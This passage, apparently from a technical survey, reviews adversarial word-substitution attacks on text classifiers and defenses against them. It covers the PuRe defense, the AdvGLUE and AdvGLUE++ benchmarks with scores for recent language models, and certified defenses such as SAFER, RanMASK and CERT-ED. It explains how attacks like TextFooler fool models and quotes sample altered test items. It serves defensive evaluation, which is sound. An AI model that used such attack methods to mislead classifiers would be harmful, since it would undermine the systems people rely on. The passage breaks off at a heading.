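Wang and colleagues also tested defenses on eight datasets, including six for classification. They again attacked the whole test sets with TextAttack's defaults, but added a third attack, PWWS, and brought back some defenses from TextDefender, including SAFER and DNE. The new datasets include SUBJ (sentences labeled as subjective or objective), CR (customer reviews) and SICK (sentence pairs labeled by how their meanings are related).

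Their own method, PuRe, changes the vectors that the model computes for the words in its last layer. If *X* is the matrix of these vectors and *v*₁ is the direction in which they are largest overall, PuRe removes the part of every vector that lies along *v*₁:

*X* ← *X* − (*Xv*₁)*v*₁ᵀ.

Wang and colleagues reason that a small change in the text is less likely to push it across the decision boundary when no single direction dominates. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler, in percent.

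| Defense | SST-2 | SUBJ | CR | MR | MRPC | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.32 | 25.30 | 3.99 | 5.35 | 2.32 | 20.81 |
| PGD | 12.63 | 46.90 | 14.63 | 11.35 | 9.86 | 37.18 |
| FreeLB | 10.76 | 44.40 | 11.70 | 7.32 | 11.48 | 28.05 |
| TA-VAT | 12.19 | 50.25 | 15.16 | 11.82 | 8.70 | 35.51 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 18.07 | 38.60 | 10.11 | 15.38 | 4.06 | 29.17 |
| SAFER | 7.58 | 32.90 | 9.84 | 10.79 | 3.07 | 27.78 |
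| PuRe | 30.37 | 67.85 | 37.23 | 25.89 | 17.22 | 38.67 |

Embedding-perturbation training looks better here than in the earlier benchmark. FreeLB helped on all six datasets and added 19 points on SUBJ, while PGD added 22 there and 16 on SICK. Label smoothing did better than the embedding methods only on SST-2 and MR, the two film-review datasets in both benchmarks. The choice of datasets therefore affects which kind of defense seems stronger. However, this table covers only BERT, which benefited more from FreeLB than RoBERTa did in the earlier benchmark.

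Results also varied between the two benchmarks, even though the same group repeated the test. On SST-2 with BERT under TextFooler, Flooding-X's accuracy fell from 11.64% in the first benchmark to 4.12% in the second, while PGD's rose from 8.73% to 12.63%. These changes are as large as many of the gaps between defenses, and larger than sampling error would explain.

PuRe has the highest accuracy in every column of the table, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with TTSO or TTSO++. In the earlier benchmark, TTSO kept 41.63% accuracy on SST-2, 35.27% on MR and 41.62% on MRPC with the same model, all well above PuRe's accuracy. If most of TTSO's gain is an artifact, PuRe may still be the better defense. Testing both with calibrated attacks would show which is stronger.

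PuRe also helped the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 much less, raising its accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 5.66% to 9.06%. Removing the three largest directions instead of one raised it to 13.18% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 93.47% to 91.16%. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack on a larger generative model affects several directions, so removing one blocks less of the attack.

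## Fixed test sets of adversarial examples: AdvGLUE and its successors

The benchmarks described so far attack each model separately, so each model faces different altered texts, and people rarely check whether the original labels still fit. A tester can instead generate the altered texts once, have people discard those whose labels no longer fit, and give every model the same set. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, the best-known test set of this kind.

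### Fourteen attacks on five tasks

AdvGLUE covers five of the nine GLUE tasks: SST-2 (film reviews), QQP (whether two Quora questions mean the same thing), MNLI and RTE (whether one text follows from another) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). Wang, Xu and colleagues left out tasks with too little data or no suitable attack.

AdvGLUE contains labeled texts from GLUE's development sets that were altered with ten automatic methods. It also includes examples from four collections that people wrote directly or through templates.

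| Type | Methods | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO (synonyms from HowNet, found by particle swarm), CompAttack (a gradient-based mixture of the others) | 2,546 |
| Sentence changes | SCPN, T3 and AdvFever (changed syntax); StressTest and CheckList (added distractions, such as "and true is true" or a web address) | 1,685 |
| Human-written | CheckList and StressTest templates (negation, time, numbers); ANLI and AdvSQuAD | 747 |

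AdvGLUE is therefore a broader test than the word-substitution benchmarks. Only 431 of its 4,978 test items, about 9%, come from TextFooler.

Wang, Xu and colleagues attacked three models fine-tuned on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.

### What the filters removed

Each automatically altered text had to fool all three models, including the two that the attack had not targeted. For word-level attacks, at most 15% of the words could differ from the original. For sentence-level attacks, the filter kept the texts with the highest automatic scores for similarity to their originals. Five crowdworkers then labeled each remaining text, and at least four had to choose the original label.

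The table gives the share of successful word-level examples that each check removed, in percent, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Didn't fool all three models | Too many changed words | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
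| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the examples they read, depending on the task. The paper's abstract says that around 90% of all the examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators too, but the table doesn't support that figure. Automatic checks removed most of the examples before anyone read them, most often because an example failed to fool a second or third model, which doesn't show whether its meaning changed.

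Workers' labeling mistakes caused some of those rejections. When the same workers labeled unaltered texts, each was right 89% of the time on SST-2 and 80% on MNLI. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of unaltered SST-2 texts and 25% of unaltered MNLI texts would also have failed the four-out-of-five rule. The rejection rates for attacked texts were still much higher, at 57% to 78% for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, and 22% to 54% for TextBugger, which misspells words.

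Wang, Xu and colleagues did not apply these filters to the added distractions or the human-written examples, because they considered these examples valid by design or already checked. The two groups together make up 35% of the test set.

### One sentence's way into the test set

One SST-2 sentence labeled negative includes the words "this clever idea is far less funny than the original", where the original is a film called *Killers from Space*. The attack used BERT to find plausible words for each position and replaced "less" with "smaller". All three models' predictions changed to positive. The attack had changed one word in 15, or 7%, so the text passed the second check. At least four of the five annotators then labeled it negative, and it entered the set.

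Wang, Xu and colleagues deliberately kept texts with errors if the annotators agreed on the label. AdvGLUE therefore tests whether an altered text keeps its label, and the text may still look strange, as in the ungrammatical phrase "far smaller funny".

The filters also let through at least one wrong label. In a QQP example from the paper, the first question was "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?", the second asked the same about age 24, and the pair was labeled "not equivalent". A syntactic attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?", which makes the two equivalent. The models answered "equivalent", and AdvGLUE counts this as an error.

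### Scores for standard and robustly trained models

The table gives average scores over the five tasks, in percent. The clean score is for GLUE's ordinary development sets. SMART, like FreeLB, shifts the word vectors during training, but it penalizes the model when the shift changes the model's output.

| Model | Clean | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.7 | 30.3 |
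| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.3 | 50.5 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.6 | 53.7 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.1 | 46.0 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

RoBERTa trained with FreeLB scores 50.47 in the paper and 50.48 on the AdvGLUE leaderboard, against 50.21 for RoBERTa alone. That gain of about a quarter of a point is well within the sampling error on these averages, roughly 1.7 points either way, so FreeLB made no measurable difference overall. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points (the 3.71 in the paper's text doesn't match its table) but lowered BERT's by 3.4. Replacing RoBERTa with DeBERTa raised the score by more than ten points, far more than any of the training methods did.

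FreeLB's average conceals large movements in both directions. Its score rose by 17 points on RTE and fell by 19 and 12 points on the two halves of MNLI. The breakdown by attack is more informative:

| Source of the items | RoBERTa | With FreeLB | With SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 56.5 | 52.0 | 62.9 |
| TextBugger | 57.2 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| BERT-Attack | 60.5 | 52.9 | 65.1 |
| SememePSO | 49.8 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
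| CompAttack | 55.9 | 52.2 | 61.4 |
| Changed syntax | 50.5 | 50.8 | 55.3 |
| Added distractions | 41.9 | 37.7 | 40.1 |
| CheckList templates | 37.8 | 66.9 | 39.3 |
| StressTest templates | 28.4 | 23.7 | 28.4 |
| ANLI | 16.6 | 29.0 | 15.5 |
| AdvSQuAD | 35.1 | 64.9 | 31.6 |

FreeLB scored lower than plain RoBERTa on four of the five word-level attacks, the kind it is supposed to help with, while SMART improved on all five. FreeLB's gains came from three of the human-written collections. One of them, AdvSQuAD, contributes only 57 items, and the correct answer to all of them is "not answered", so a model that leans toward that answer scores higher without being more robust.

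These results fit Wang and Lin's later finding that FreeLB barely helped RoBERTa against live attacks. The results don't cover FreeLB++, because Wang, Xu and colleagues chose among the settings in FreeLB's published code. They also tuned the models unequally, searching over many settings for SMART and FreeLB but listing only one for RoBERTa. They picked InfoBERT's settings partly by its AdvGLUE test score, and it still came last among the RoBERTa models.

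### What a fixed set can and cannot show

Testing a model on a fixed set takes little computation. AdvGLUE requires 4,978 classifications, while TextFooler needed about 317,000 to attack undefended BERT on 1,000 news items in TextDefender. Because the texts stay the same, anyone can repeat the test and compare two models item by item. A fixed set is also useful for tracking a model through its updates. *Robustness Over Time* (2023), for example, used AdvGLUE items to compare successive versions of the same language models.

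A fixed set also avoids the overconfidence problem, because the texts already exist and no search depends on the model's confidence scores. The model is scored only on its predicted labels. Running temperature-trained models such as TTSO on AdvGLUE would be a quick check on whether their large gains against live attacks are real.

The main drawback of a fixed test set is that the attack never adapts to the model being tested. The filter kept only examples that fooled all three attacked models, so those models would score zero on them. When Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again from a different random start, the new copy answered 50% to 60% of the word-level items correctly. This doesn't show that the new copy was robust, because many of the examples had exploited quirks of the particular copies they were made on, and a live attack would have exploited the new copy's own quirks.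 In Wang and Lin's tests, TextFooler, run live, left a smaller RoBERTa with 7.8% accuracy on SST-2. That attack also had no human filter and no cap on changed words, so adaptation explains only part of the gap between the two results.

The same mechanism favors models unlike the ones attacked, which can score well because nobody looked for their particular weaknesses. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge the concern and reply that their examples transfer, since ELECTRA, which they had not attacked, scored lower than RoBERTa. That shows the examples can fool an unrelated model, but it doesn't make the comparison fair. A high score on AdvGLUE means that a model copes with those particular texts, but it doesn't measure how many errors a new attack would find.

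The last problem is that test items can enter training data. The development set has been public from the start. The test set was hidden until January 25, 2024, when its creators released it with full annotations, so the training data of any model trained since may include the answers. Some researchers train on such items deliberately. *Generalizing Trust* (2025), for example, fine-tuned models on 40% of AdvGLUE's successor, AdvGLUE++. Accidental exposure is hard to rule out. The usual check looks for word sequences that appear in both the test and the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) trained models from scratch with known test items mixed in and found that such checks don't identify contamination accurately.

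Some evidence suggests that exposure to a benchmark matters less than one might fear. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) gave eight large language models texts from GLUE and ANLI after damaging them, for example by removing every noun or shuffling the words. Models often kept much of their accuracy, which is a bad sign because a text without nouns may no longer support the answer. They found no link between accuracy on damaged texts and signs that a model had seen the benchmark, and their strongest evidence came from 368 new items that no model could have seen. They conclude that the datasets contain shortcuts, which are clues that give away the label without the model having to understand the text. They didn't test AdvGLUE, but its texts come from the same sources.

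### AdvGLUE++ and the first prompted models

By 2023 researchers wanted to test chatbots, which need no fine-tuning on GLUE. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) used AdvGLUE's development set because the test set was still hidden. For *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had the full test set because several of them had created it. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it and then built AdvGLUE++.

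AdvGLUE++ comes from repeating the word-level attacks on three open chatbots of the time, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. Instead of label scores, the attacks used the probability that the model would write each possible answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1 | 87.6 |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4 | 78.2 |
| AdvGLUE++, made on Alpaca | 49.2 | 55.6 |
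| AdvGLUE++, made on Vicuna | 50.4 | 59.0 |
| AdvGLUE++, made on StableVicuna | 59.7 | 63.3 |

On AdvGLUE, GPT-4 scored well above the best fine-tuned model on the leaderboard, which scored 65.8% by the same average, even though that model did better on unaltered texts (92.7%). On AdvGLUE++, GPT-4 lost most of its advantage. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that both GPT models remain vulnerable to strong attacks. The result also suggests that AdvGLUE overstated the GPT models' robustness because its examples came from attacks on BERT and RoBERTa.

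The results on individual tasks complicate this. With the texts made on Alpaca, GPT-4's accuracy was higher than on AdvGLUE for SST-2 (77.2% compared with 69.9%), but lower for RTE (48.6% compared with 88.8%) and QQP (23.1% compared with 92.2%). Guessing on QQP would give about 50%, but GPT-4 chose the opposite of the listed answer most of the time. Either effective attacks or wrong labels could cause this. Changing one word in a pair of duplicate questions can easily give them different meanings, and Wang, Chen and colleagues describe no human filtering of AdvGLUE++. For the original AdvGLUE, people rejected about two thirds of the word-level QQP examples they read.

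The wording of the instruction also affected the scores. A more detailed task description lowered GPT-4's AdvGLUE accuracy from 78.2% to 74.7%, while a warning about typos and swapped synonyms left it almost unchanged at 78.4%. With that warning, GPT-3.5 gave an answer that wasn't one of the permitted options for 9.8% of the altered texts and 2.6% of the unaltered ones. GPT-4 sometimes called a review "neutral" when it had to choose between positive and negative. Such answers count as errors, though the attack wasn't designed to cause them. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), another benchmark, PromptBench, attacks the wording of prompts, whereas AdvGLUE alters the text to be classified.

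### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both sets. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) includes AdvGLUE in tests of recent open models, and *Decomposed Trust* (2025) measures how far accuracy drops from GLUE to AdvGLUE++ in compressed models. The widest recent comparison comes from a testing platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Popovic and colleagues tested over 50 models with its first version in *aiXamine* (2025) and singled out GPT-4o's weakness on the MNLI items. By August 2026 the project had covered 121 models, and Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues list results by task for 20 of them in *aiXamine* (2026).

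The table shows seven of these, in percent. The averages give each of the five tasks equal weight. In the original, "GPT-5" refers to GPT-5 mini, "Claude-4.5" to Claude Haiku 4.5, and "Gemini 3" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | RTE in AdvGLUE | RTE in AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 |
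| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.5 | 57.6 | 86.4 | 51.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 | 90.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 70.0 | 60.2 | 84.0 | 42.2 |

AdvGLUE still separates the best of these models from the worst, and none is close to 100%. But the test used only 576 items, the number in the public development set without one half of MNLI, so the average has a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way. Twelve of the 20 models score between 74% and 81%, too close together for a dependable ranking. Most of the gap between the best and worst models comes from MNLI and SST-2, which have only 121 and 148 items. Scores range from 50% to 87% on MNLI and from 56% to 85% on SST-2. A company's newer small model doesn't always score higher than its older one, as Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5 both score 72%.

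These scores don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do. The commercial models were tested in November and December 2025, and most were the smaller, cheaper versions. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues also don't report accuracy on the unaltered originals, so a low score could reflect poor ability at the task as easily as a lack of robustness.

The study's most striking result has a similar problem. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9% on the two sets combined, and a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6%. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in robustness, saying that the training makes the model so certain that small changes lead it to a wrong answer. But guessing would give about 47% on these tasks, and even a brittle model should be right fairly often, particularly on texts not designed to fool it. A score near zero more likely means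 that most answers were missing, cut off or in the wrong format. Reporting the share of unusable answers, as *DecodingTrust* does, would help show which explanation is right.

AdvGLUE++ has 38,054 items in this comparison, so sampling error is small, but it isn't clear what the scores measure. On RTE, models that score 84% to 90% on AdvGLUE score close to 50% on AdvGLUE++, which is what guessing would give. QQP scores on AdvGLUE++ are also low, between 46% and 61% for all 20 models. Some attacks may have changed the correct answer while the label stayed the same. If that happened to 45% of the items in a two-label task, a perfect reader would score 55%. Models can also rank in opposite orders on the two sets. On MNLI, GPT-5 mini leads Qwen3.5 4B by 22 points on AdvGLUE and trails it by 13 on AdvGLUE++. Having people relabel a few hundred AdvGLUE++ items would show how many of the apparent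 errors are correct answers to the changed text.

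## Certified defenses: what a proof adds and what it assumes

Live attacks and fixed test sets both try a model on particular altered texts, and neither shows how it would handle the texts nobody tried. Suppose an attacker may change 13 words of a 44-word news item, as in TextDefender, and each word has 50 possible replacements. The number of texts with exactly 13 changes is

C(44, 13) × 50¹³ ≈ 6 × 10³²,

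where C(44, 13), about 52 billion, is the number of ways to choose 13 words out of 44. A computer that classified a billion texts a second would need about 20 million billion years to check them all.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) measured how much a search can miss in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They allowed so few changes that they could test every altered text. With up to three typing errors in a film-review sentence, there were at most 1.4 million versions. A small network trained on examples from the HotFlip attack kept 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip, but only 25.8% when they checked every version. With synonyms, which gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence, accuracy fell only from 76.8% to 74.6%. Nobody can measure the gap this way for a set of 10³² texts.

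### Interval bounds on a two-word text

Interval bound propagation covers all the permitted texts at once by calculating with ranges of numbers. For example, a classifier might represent each word by two numbers, add up the numbers for the whole text, subtract 1, and label the text "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| great | (2, 1) |
| superb | (3, 0) |
| fine | (1, 1.5) |
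| film | (0, 1) |
| movie | (0.5, 0.5) |

"Great film" scores 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 3. The attacker may replace "great" with "superb" or "fine", and "film" with "movie". The box around the first three words runs from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 0 to 1.5 in the second. The box around the other two runs from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1. The lowest score anywhere in the boxes is therefore

1 + 0 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5.

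The lower bound of 0.5 is above zero, so the classifier labels all six possible texts positive. The real minimum is 2.5, for "fine film" and "fine movie". The bound is loose because it uses the corner (1, 0), which takes one number from "fine" and the other from "superb", and no word lies there. If the classifier subtracted 2 instead of 1, the bound would be −0.5 and the proof would fail, although every text would still score at least 1.5.

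In a layer with weights *a* and a constant *b*, inputs between *l* and *u* give outputs between *μ* − *r* and *μ* + *r*, where

*μ* = *a* · (*l* + *u*) / 2 + *b* and *r* = |*a*| · (*u* − *l*) / 2.

Networks apply activation functions between such layers. Most of these functions never decrease, so applying one to both ends of a range gives the range of its outputs. The last layer's ranges then give the worst-case scores to compare.

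Huang, Stanforth and colleagues tightened the first step for attackers who may change only a few words. They calculated how much each single swap affects the first layer and multiplied that by the number of swaps allowed. In the example, the worst single swap lowers the score by 0.5, so two swaps lower it by at most 1, and the bound is 2 instead of 0.5.

Bounds are of little use on a network trained normally. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore trained the network to reduce a weighted sum of its ordinary loss and the highest loss the bounds allow. They also considered a simpler defense that gives a word and all its synonyms the same vector. But chains of synonyms connect unrelated words, and 19,122 of their 50,000 words ended up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

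### Certified accuracy is a lower bound

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a model classifies correctly and for which the method proves that no permitted change alters the answer. A text can fail the proof because an attack exists or because the bounds are loose. Accuracy under attack errs in the other direction, since it counts a text as safe whenever the search fails. If worst-case accuracy is the share of texts classified correctly under every permitted change, then

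certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Jia and colleagues published both figures for the same models. The attacker could replace each word with one of up to eight synonyms, so the median IMDB review had 10³¹ possible versions. All figures are percentages, and CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

| Data and model | Training | Certified | Under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
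| IMDB, CNN | Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | With randomly altered texts | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| IMDB, CNN | On interval bounds | 74.2 | 75.0 |
| IMDB, LSTM | On interval bounds | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | With randomly altered texts | 7.7 | 68.5 |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | On interval bounds | 72.7 | 75.0 |

Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack differ by less than a point for the CNN trained on interval bounds, so its worst-case accuracy is known almost exactly. For the CNN trained with randomly altered texts, it could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A table that ranked one model's certified accuracy against another's accuracy under attack would compare a lower bound on worst-case accuracy with an upper bound. A model with 70% certified accuracy may be safer than one that keeps 80% under TextFooler, but we can't tell from those two numbers alone.

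Computing the proofs for 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours. The training, however, lowered the CNN's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

Model depth is the other limit on certified defenses. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for BERT because the bounds became too loose.

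### Random synonyms and the SAFER guarantee

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the layers, so it works with BERT. In *SAFER*, Ye and colleagues randomly replace words in copies of the text, drawing each replacement from a set of up to 100 related words, and take the most common label among the copies. If an attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the defender draws from the synonym's set instead. The two sets share most of their words, so most copies could equally have come from the original text.

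For each word, let *q* be the smallest share of its set that it has in common with the set of any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share of the copies can move by more than

*Q* = 1 − *q*₁*q*₂ … *q*ₗ.

The prediction is safe if the top label leads the runner-up by more than 2*Q*. For example, suppose a text has three words with synonyms, and their overlaps are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.98. *Q* is then about 0.16, so the lead must be larger than 0.32. If 90% of the text's copies are labeled positive and 10% negative, the lead is 0.80 and the prediction is safe. With 20 words at 0.95 each, *Q* would be 0.64, and no lead could be large enough because it would have to exceed 1.28 and the maximum is 1.

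Larger sets overlap more but change the text more. With a CNN on IMDB, 20 words per set gave 88.5% clean and 65.6% certified accuracy, 100 words gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and 1,000 words gave 67.5% and 65.1%. Ye and colleagues compared the 100-word result with the two interval methods on the same type of network, where Jia and colleagues' method certified 79.7% and Huang, Stanforth and colleagues' method certified 78.7%. With BERT, SAFER reached 87.35%.

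A smoothing certificate holds with a stated confidence, often 95%, because the defender estimates each label's share of the predictions from a finite number of randomized copies of the text. An interval bound holds with certainty.

### A RanMASK certificate with numbers

RanMASK hides random words instead of replacing them. If a masked copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text. Only copies that show at least one changed word can receive a different label. For a text of *h* words with *k* visible and *d* changed, the share of such copies is

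Δ = 1 − C(*h* − *d*, *k*) / C(*h*, *k*).

When 90% of the words in a 44-word news item are masked, four stay visible in each copy. If at least 95% of the copies are labeled "sports" and the attacker changes five words, Δ, the share of copies that show a changed word, is 0.394. Even if all those copies switched label, at least 95% − 39.4% = 55.6% would still be labeled "sports", so the prediction is safe. With six changed words, Δ is 0.456 and only 49.4% are certain to keep the label, which is less than a majority. The certificate therefore covers changes to any five words, whatever the attacker puts in their place.

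Zeng and colleagues use a more generous condition:

*p* − *β*Δ > 0.5,

where *p* is the share of copies with the correct label and *β* is that share among the copies of the original text that show at least one word the attacker will change. The reasoning is that copies already labeled wrongly have nothing to lose. They set *β* equal to *p*, which in the example gives 0.95 − 0.95 × 0.456 = 0.517 and raises the certificate to six words.

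This last step isn't a proof, because Zeng and colleagues checked the approximation by averaging over randomly chosen words, but an attacker chooses the words. If all the wrongly labeled copies hide the six changed words, *β* is 1 and the guaranteed share is 49.4% again. Setting *β* to 1 from the start avoids the problem but gives a smaller certificate.

The published counts of certified words also seem to be one too high. A single changed word is hidden in a share of copies equal to the masking rate, so with *β* equal to *p*, certifying one word requires *p* × masking rate > 0.5. Since *p* is at most 1, the masking rate must be above 50%. Yet Zeng and colleagues list one certified word at 40% masking on AG News and at 20% on SST-2. Their published procedure increases the count after each successful test and returns the first count that fails, which would explain the extra word. The paper's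 headline result, five words for more than half of AG News, would then be four.

### When the attacker uses other words

SAFER and the interval methods assume that the defender has the attacker's synonym list. If the attacker uses a word that isn't on it, an interval certificate still applies if the word's vector lies inside the box. In the two-word example, a word at (2, 0.5) would be covered. The defender could recalculate SAFER's certificate if the new word's set overlapped with the original word's, but with no overlap, *Q* is 1 and there is no guarantee.

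Ye and colleagues write that BERT's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least the certified 87.35%, but this is true only if TextFooler is restricted to their synonym list. They left attacks with unlisted words to future work. In TextDefender, which gave the attacker a separate list and averaged scores instead of counting votes, SAFER kept 39.5% accuracy on IMDB. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions*, call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker and defender share a list, and argue that large synonym sets or words generated by BERT would easily break such defenses.

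RanMASK needs no list of allowed replacements because its proof covers any replacement, including misspellings. This lowers its accuracy on clean text, as the results with RoBERTa show. The word counts are the published medians, so they are probably one too high.

| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy | Certified words | SST-2, clean accuracy | Certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
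| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

A news item contains many words that reveal its topic, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single word. Masking 90% of the words usually hides that one, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

These certificates also cover far fewer changes than the attacks make. To guarantee a 44-word item against TextDefender's 13 changes, RanMASK could leave only one word visible in each masked copy, because with two, more than half the copies would show a changed word. The proof also allows any replacement, so it covers some that should change the answer. If a review is certified as "positive" against two changed words, the classifier must keep that label when "good" becomes "terrible". A large certificate of this kind would therefore be a fault in a sentiment classifier.

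### Comparing certificates of different kinds

A proof about synonyms and a proof about masked words cover different sets of texts, so their certified accuracies aren't directly comparable. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, compared three smoothing methods under one synonym attack and added certificates for reordering, inserting and deleting words. SAFER draws all related words with equal probability, while Text-CRS draws close synonyms more often. CISS, the method from the causal-intervention paper, combines smoothing with interval bounds. These are the certified accuracies with BERT at the lowest noise level, in percent:

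| Data | SAFER | CISS | Text-CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 90.2 | 84.4 | 93.6 |
| IMDB | 86.4 | 84.8 | 89.6 |

Each figure comes from 500 texts, so the difference between any two has a sampling error margin of 3 to 4 points. Text-CRS's lead over SAFER is well inside that margin on AG News and close to it on the other two datasets. The table doesn't specify how large a change the certificates cover. Zhang and colleagues show separately that certified accuracy falls as the permitted change grows and then drops abruptly to zero.

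Their 64-point improvement over SAFER comes from averaging certified accuracy over five attacks. SAFER offers no guarantee against the four that reorder, insert or delete words, so they scored it as zero on those. On TextFooler, the only attack both methods certify, their method averaged 88.0% and SAFER averaged 86.5%.

Insertions are a serious gap in the older certificates. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that one added word voids any guarantee that covers only substitutions. They also consider Text-CRS's guarantee empty for arbitrary edits to texts of more than two words. A likely reason is that a word inserted at the front shifts every later word by one place. Text-CRS measures this as a total movement of 2(*n* − 1) places in a text of *n* words, but its certificate can never cover more than *n*.

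CERT-ED deletes random words, so copies of a longer and a shorter text can be identical. If each word has probability *D* of deletion and the top two labels have shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, the certificate covers

*r* = log(1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / 2) / log *D*

edits, rounded down, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word. At 90% deletion, shares of 98% and 2% give six edits. Perfect agreement also gives six, so only a higher deletion rate can extend the guarantee further.

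To compare this with RanMASK, Huang, Marchant and colleagues counted the texts that each certificate covers. Both methods used RoBERTa.

| Data | Clean accuracy, RanMASK / CERT-ED | Median certified changes | Median texts covered, as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.9 / 93.3 | 2 / 2 | 12.3 / 12.7 |
| IMDB | 86.9 / 88.3 | 2 / 2 | 14.0 / 14.5 |
| Spam email | 97.7 / 97.8 | 6 / 6 | 37.5 / 38.7 |
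| Unreliable news (SatNews) | 90.1 / 92.1 | 7 / 8 | 47.1 / 54.8 |

CERT-ED has the larger certificates on the longer texts, but most of the texts they cover are gibberish. Replacing two words of a 38-word news item with any of 50,000 vocabulary entries gives about 10¹² versions. Counted the same way, Jia and colleagues' synonym certificates cover far more texts on IMDB, with a median of 10³¹ possible versions per review, but one word outside the synonym list can defeat them. Larger certificates also didn't always mean better results under attack. CERT-ED beat RanMASK in 38 of 50 attack tests, but its results were mixed against attacks that insert words, which it was designed to cover.

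*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach by letting the deletion rate depend on the length of the text, because classifiers tolerate more deletions in long texts. An attacker who inserts words therefore changes the deletion rate, and the proof has to account for this. The median number of texts covered by the proof grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each extra edit adds about seven orders of magnitude in the SatNews results, so an increase of 30 corresponds to roughly four more edits.

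Certificates based on whole words also cover character edits, since a misspelled word counts as one changed word. An added space, as in "foot ball", counts as two edits for CERT-ED and falls outside RanMASK's guarantee.

The smoothing proofs don't depend on the size of the model, so they would apply to a large language model too. The obstacle is the amount of computation, since CERT-ED classifies 5,000 copies of each text to predict and certify its label, and Text-CRS classifies about 100,000. A larger model would also need to stay accurate with most of the words missing, and comparisons on BERT and RoBERTa can't show whether it would.

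## What human readers make of the attacks

Attack scores and certificates are both based on the assumption that an altered text keeps its correct label. Only readers can check this, and researchers have asked them three different questions: which category the text belongs to, whether it still means the same as the original, and whether it looks as if a computer changed it.

An adversarial text can keep the original's sentiment for human readers even when its meaning changes. In an example from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, a reviewer wonders how famous actors ended up in one of the "dullest" movies ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. The new word has a completely different meaning, but readers still gave the review the most negative rating possible, perhaps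 because they took "neatest" as sarcasm.

### Nine attacks, 378 readers

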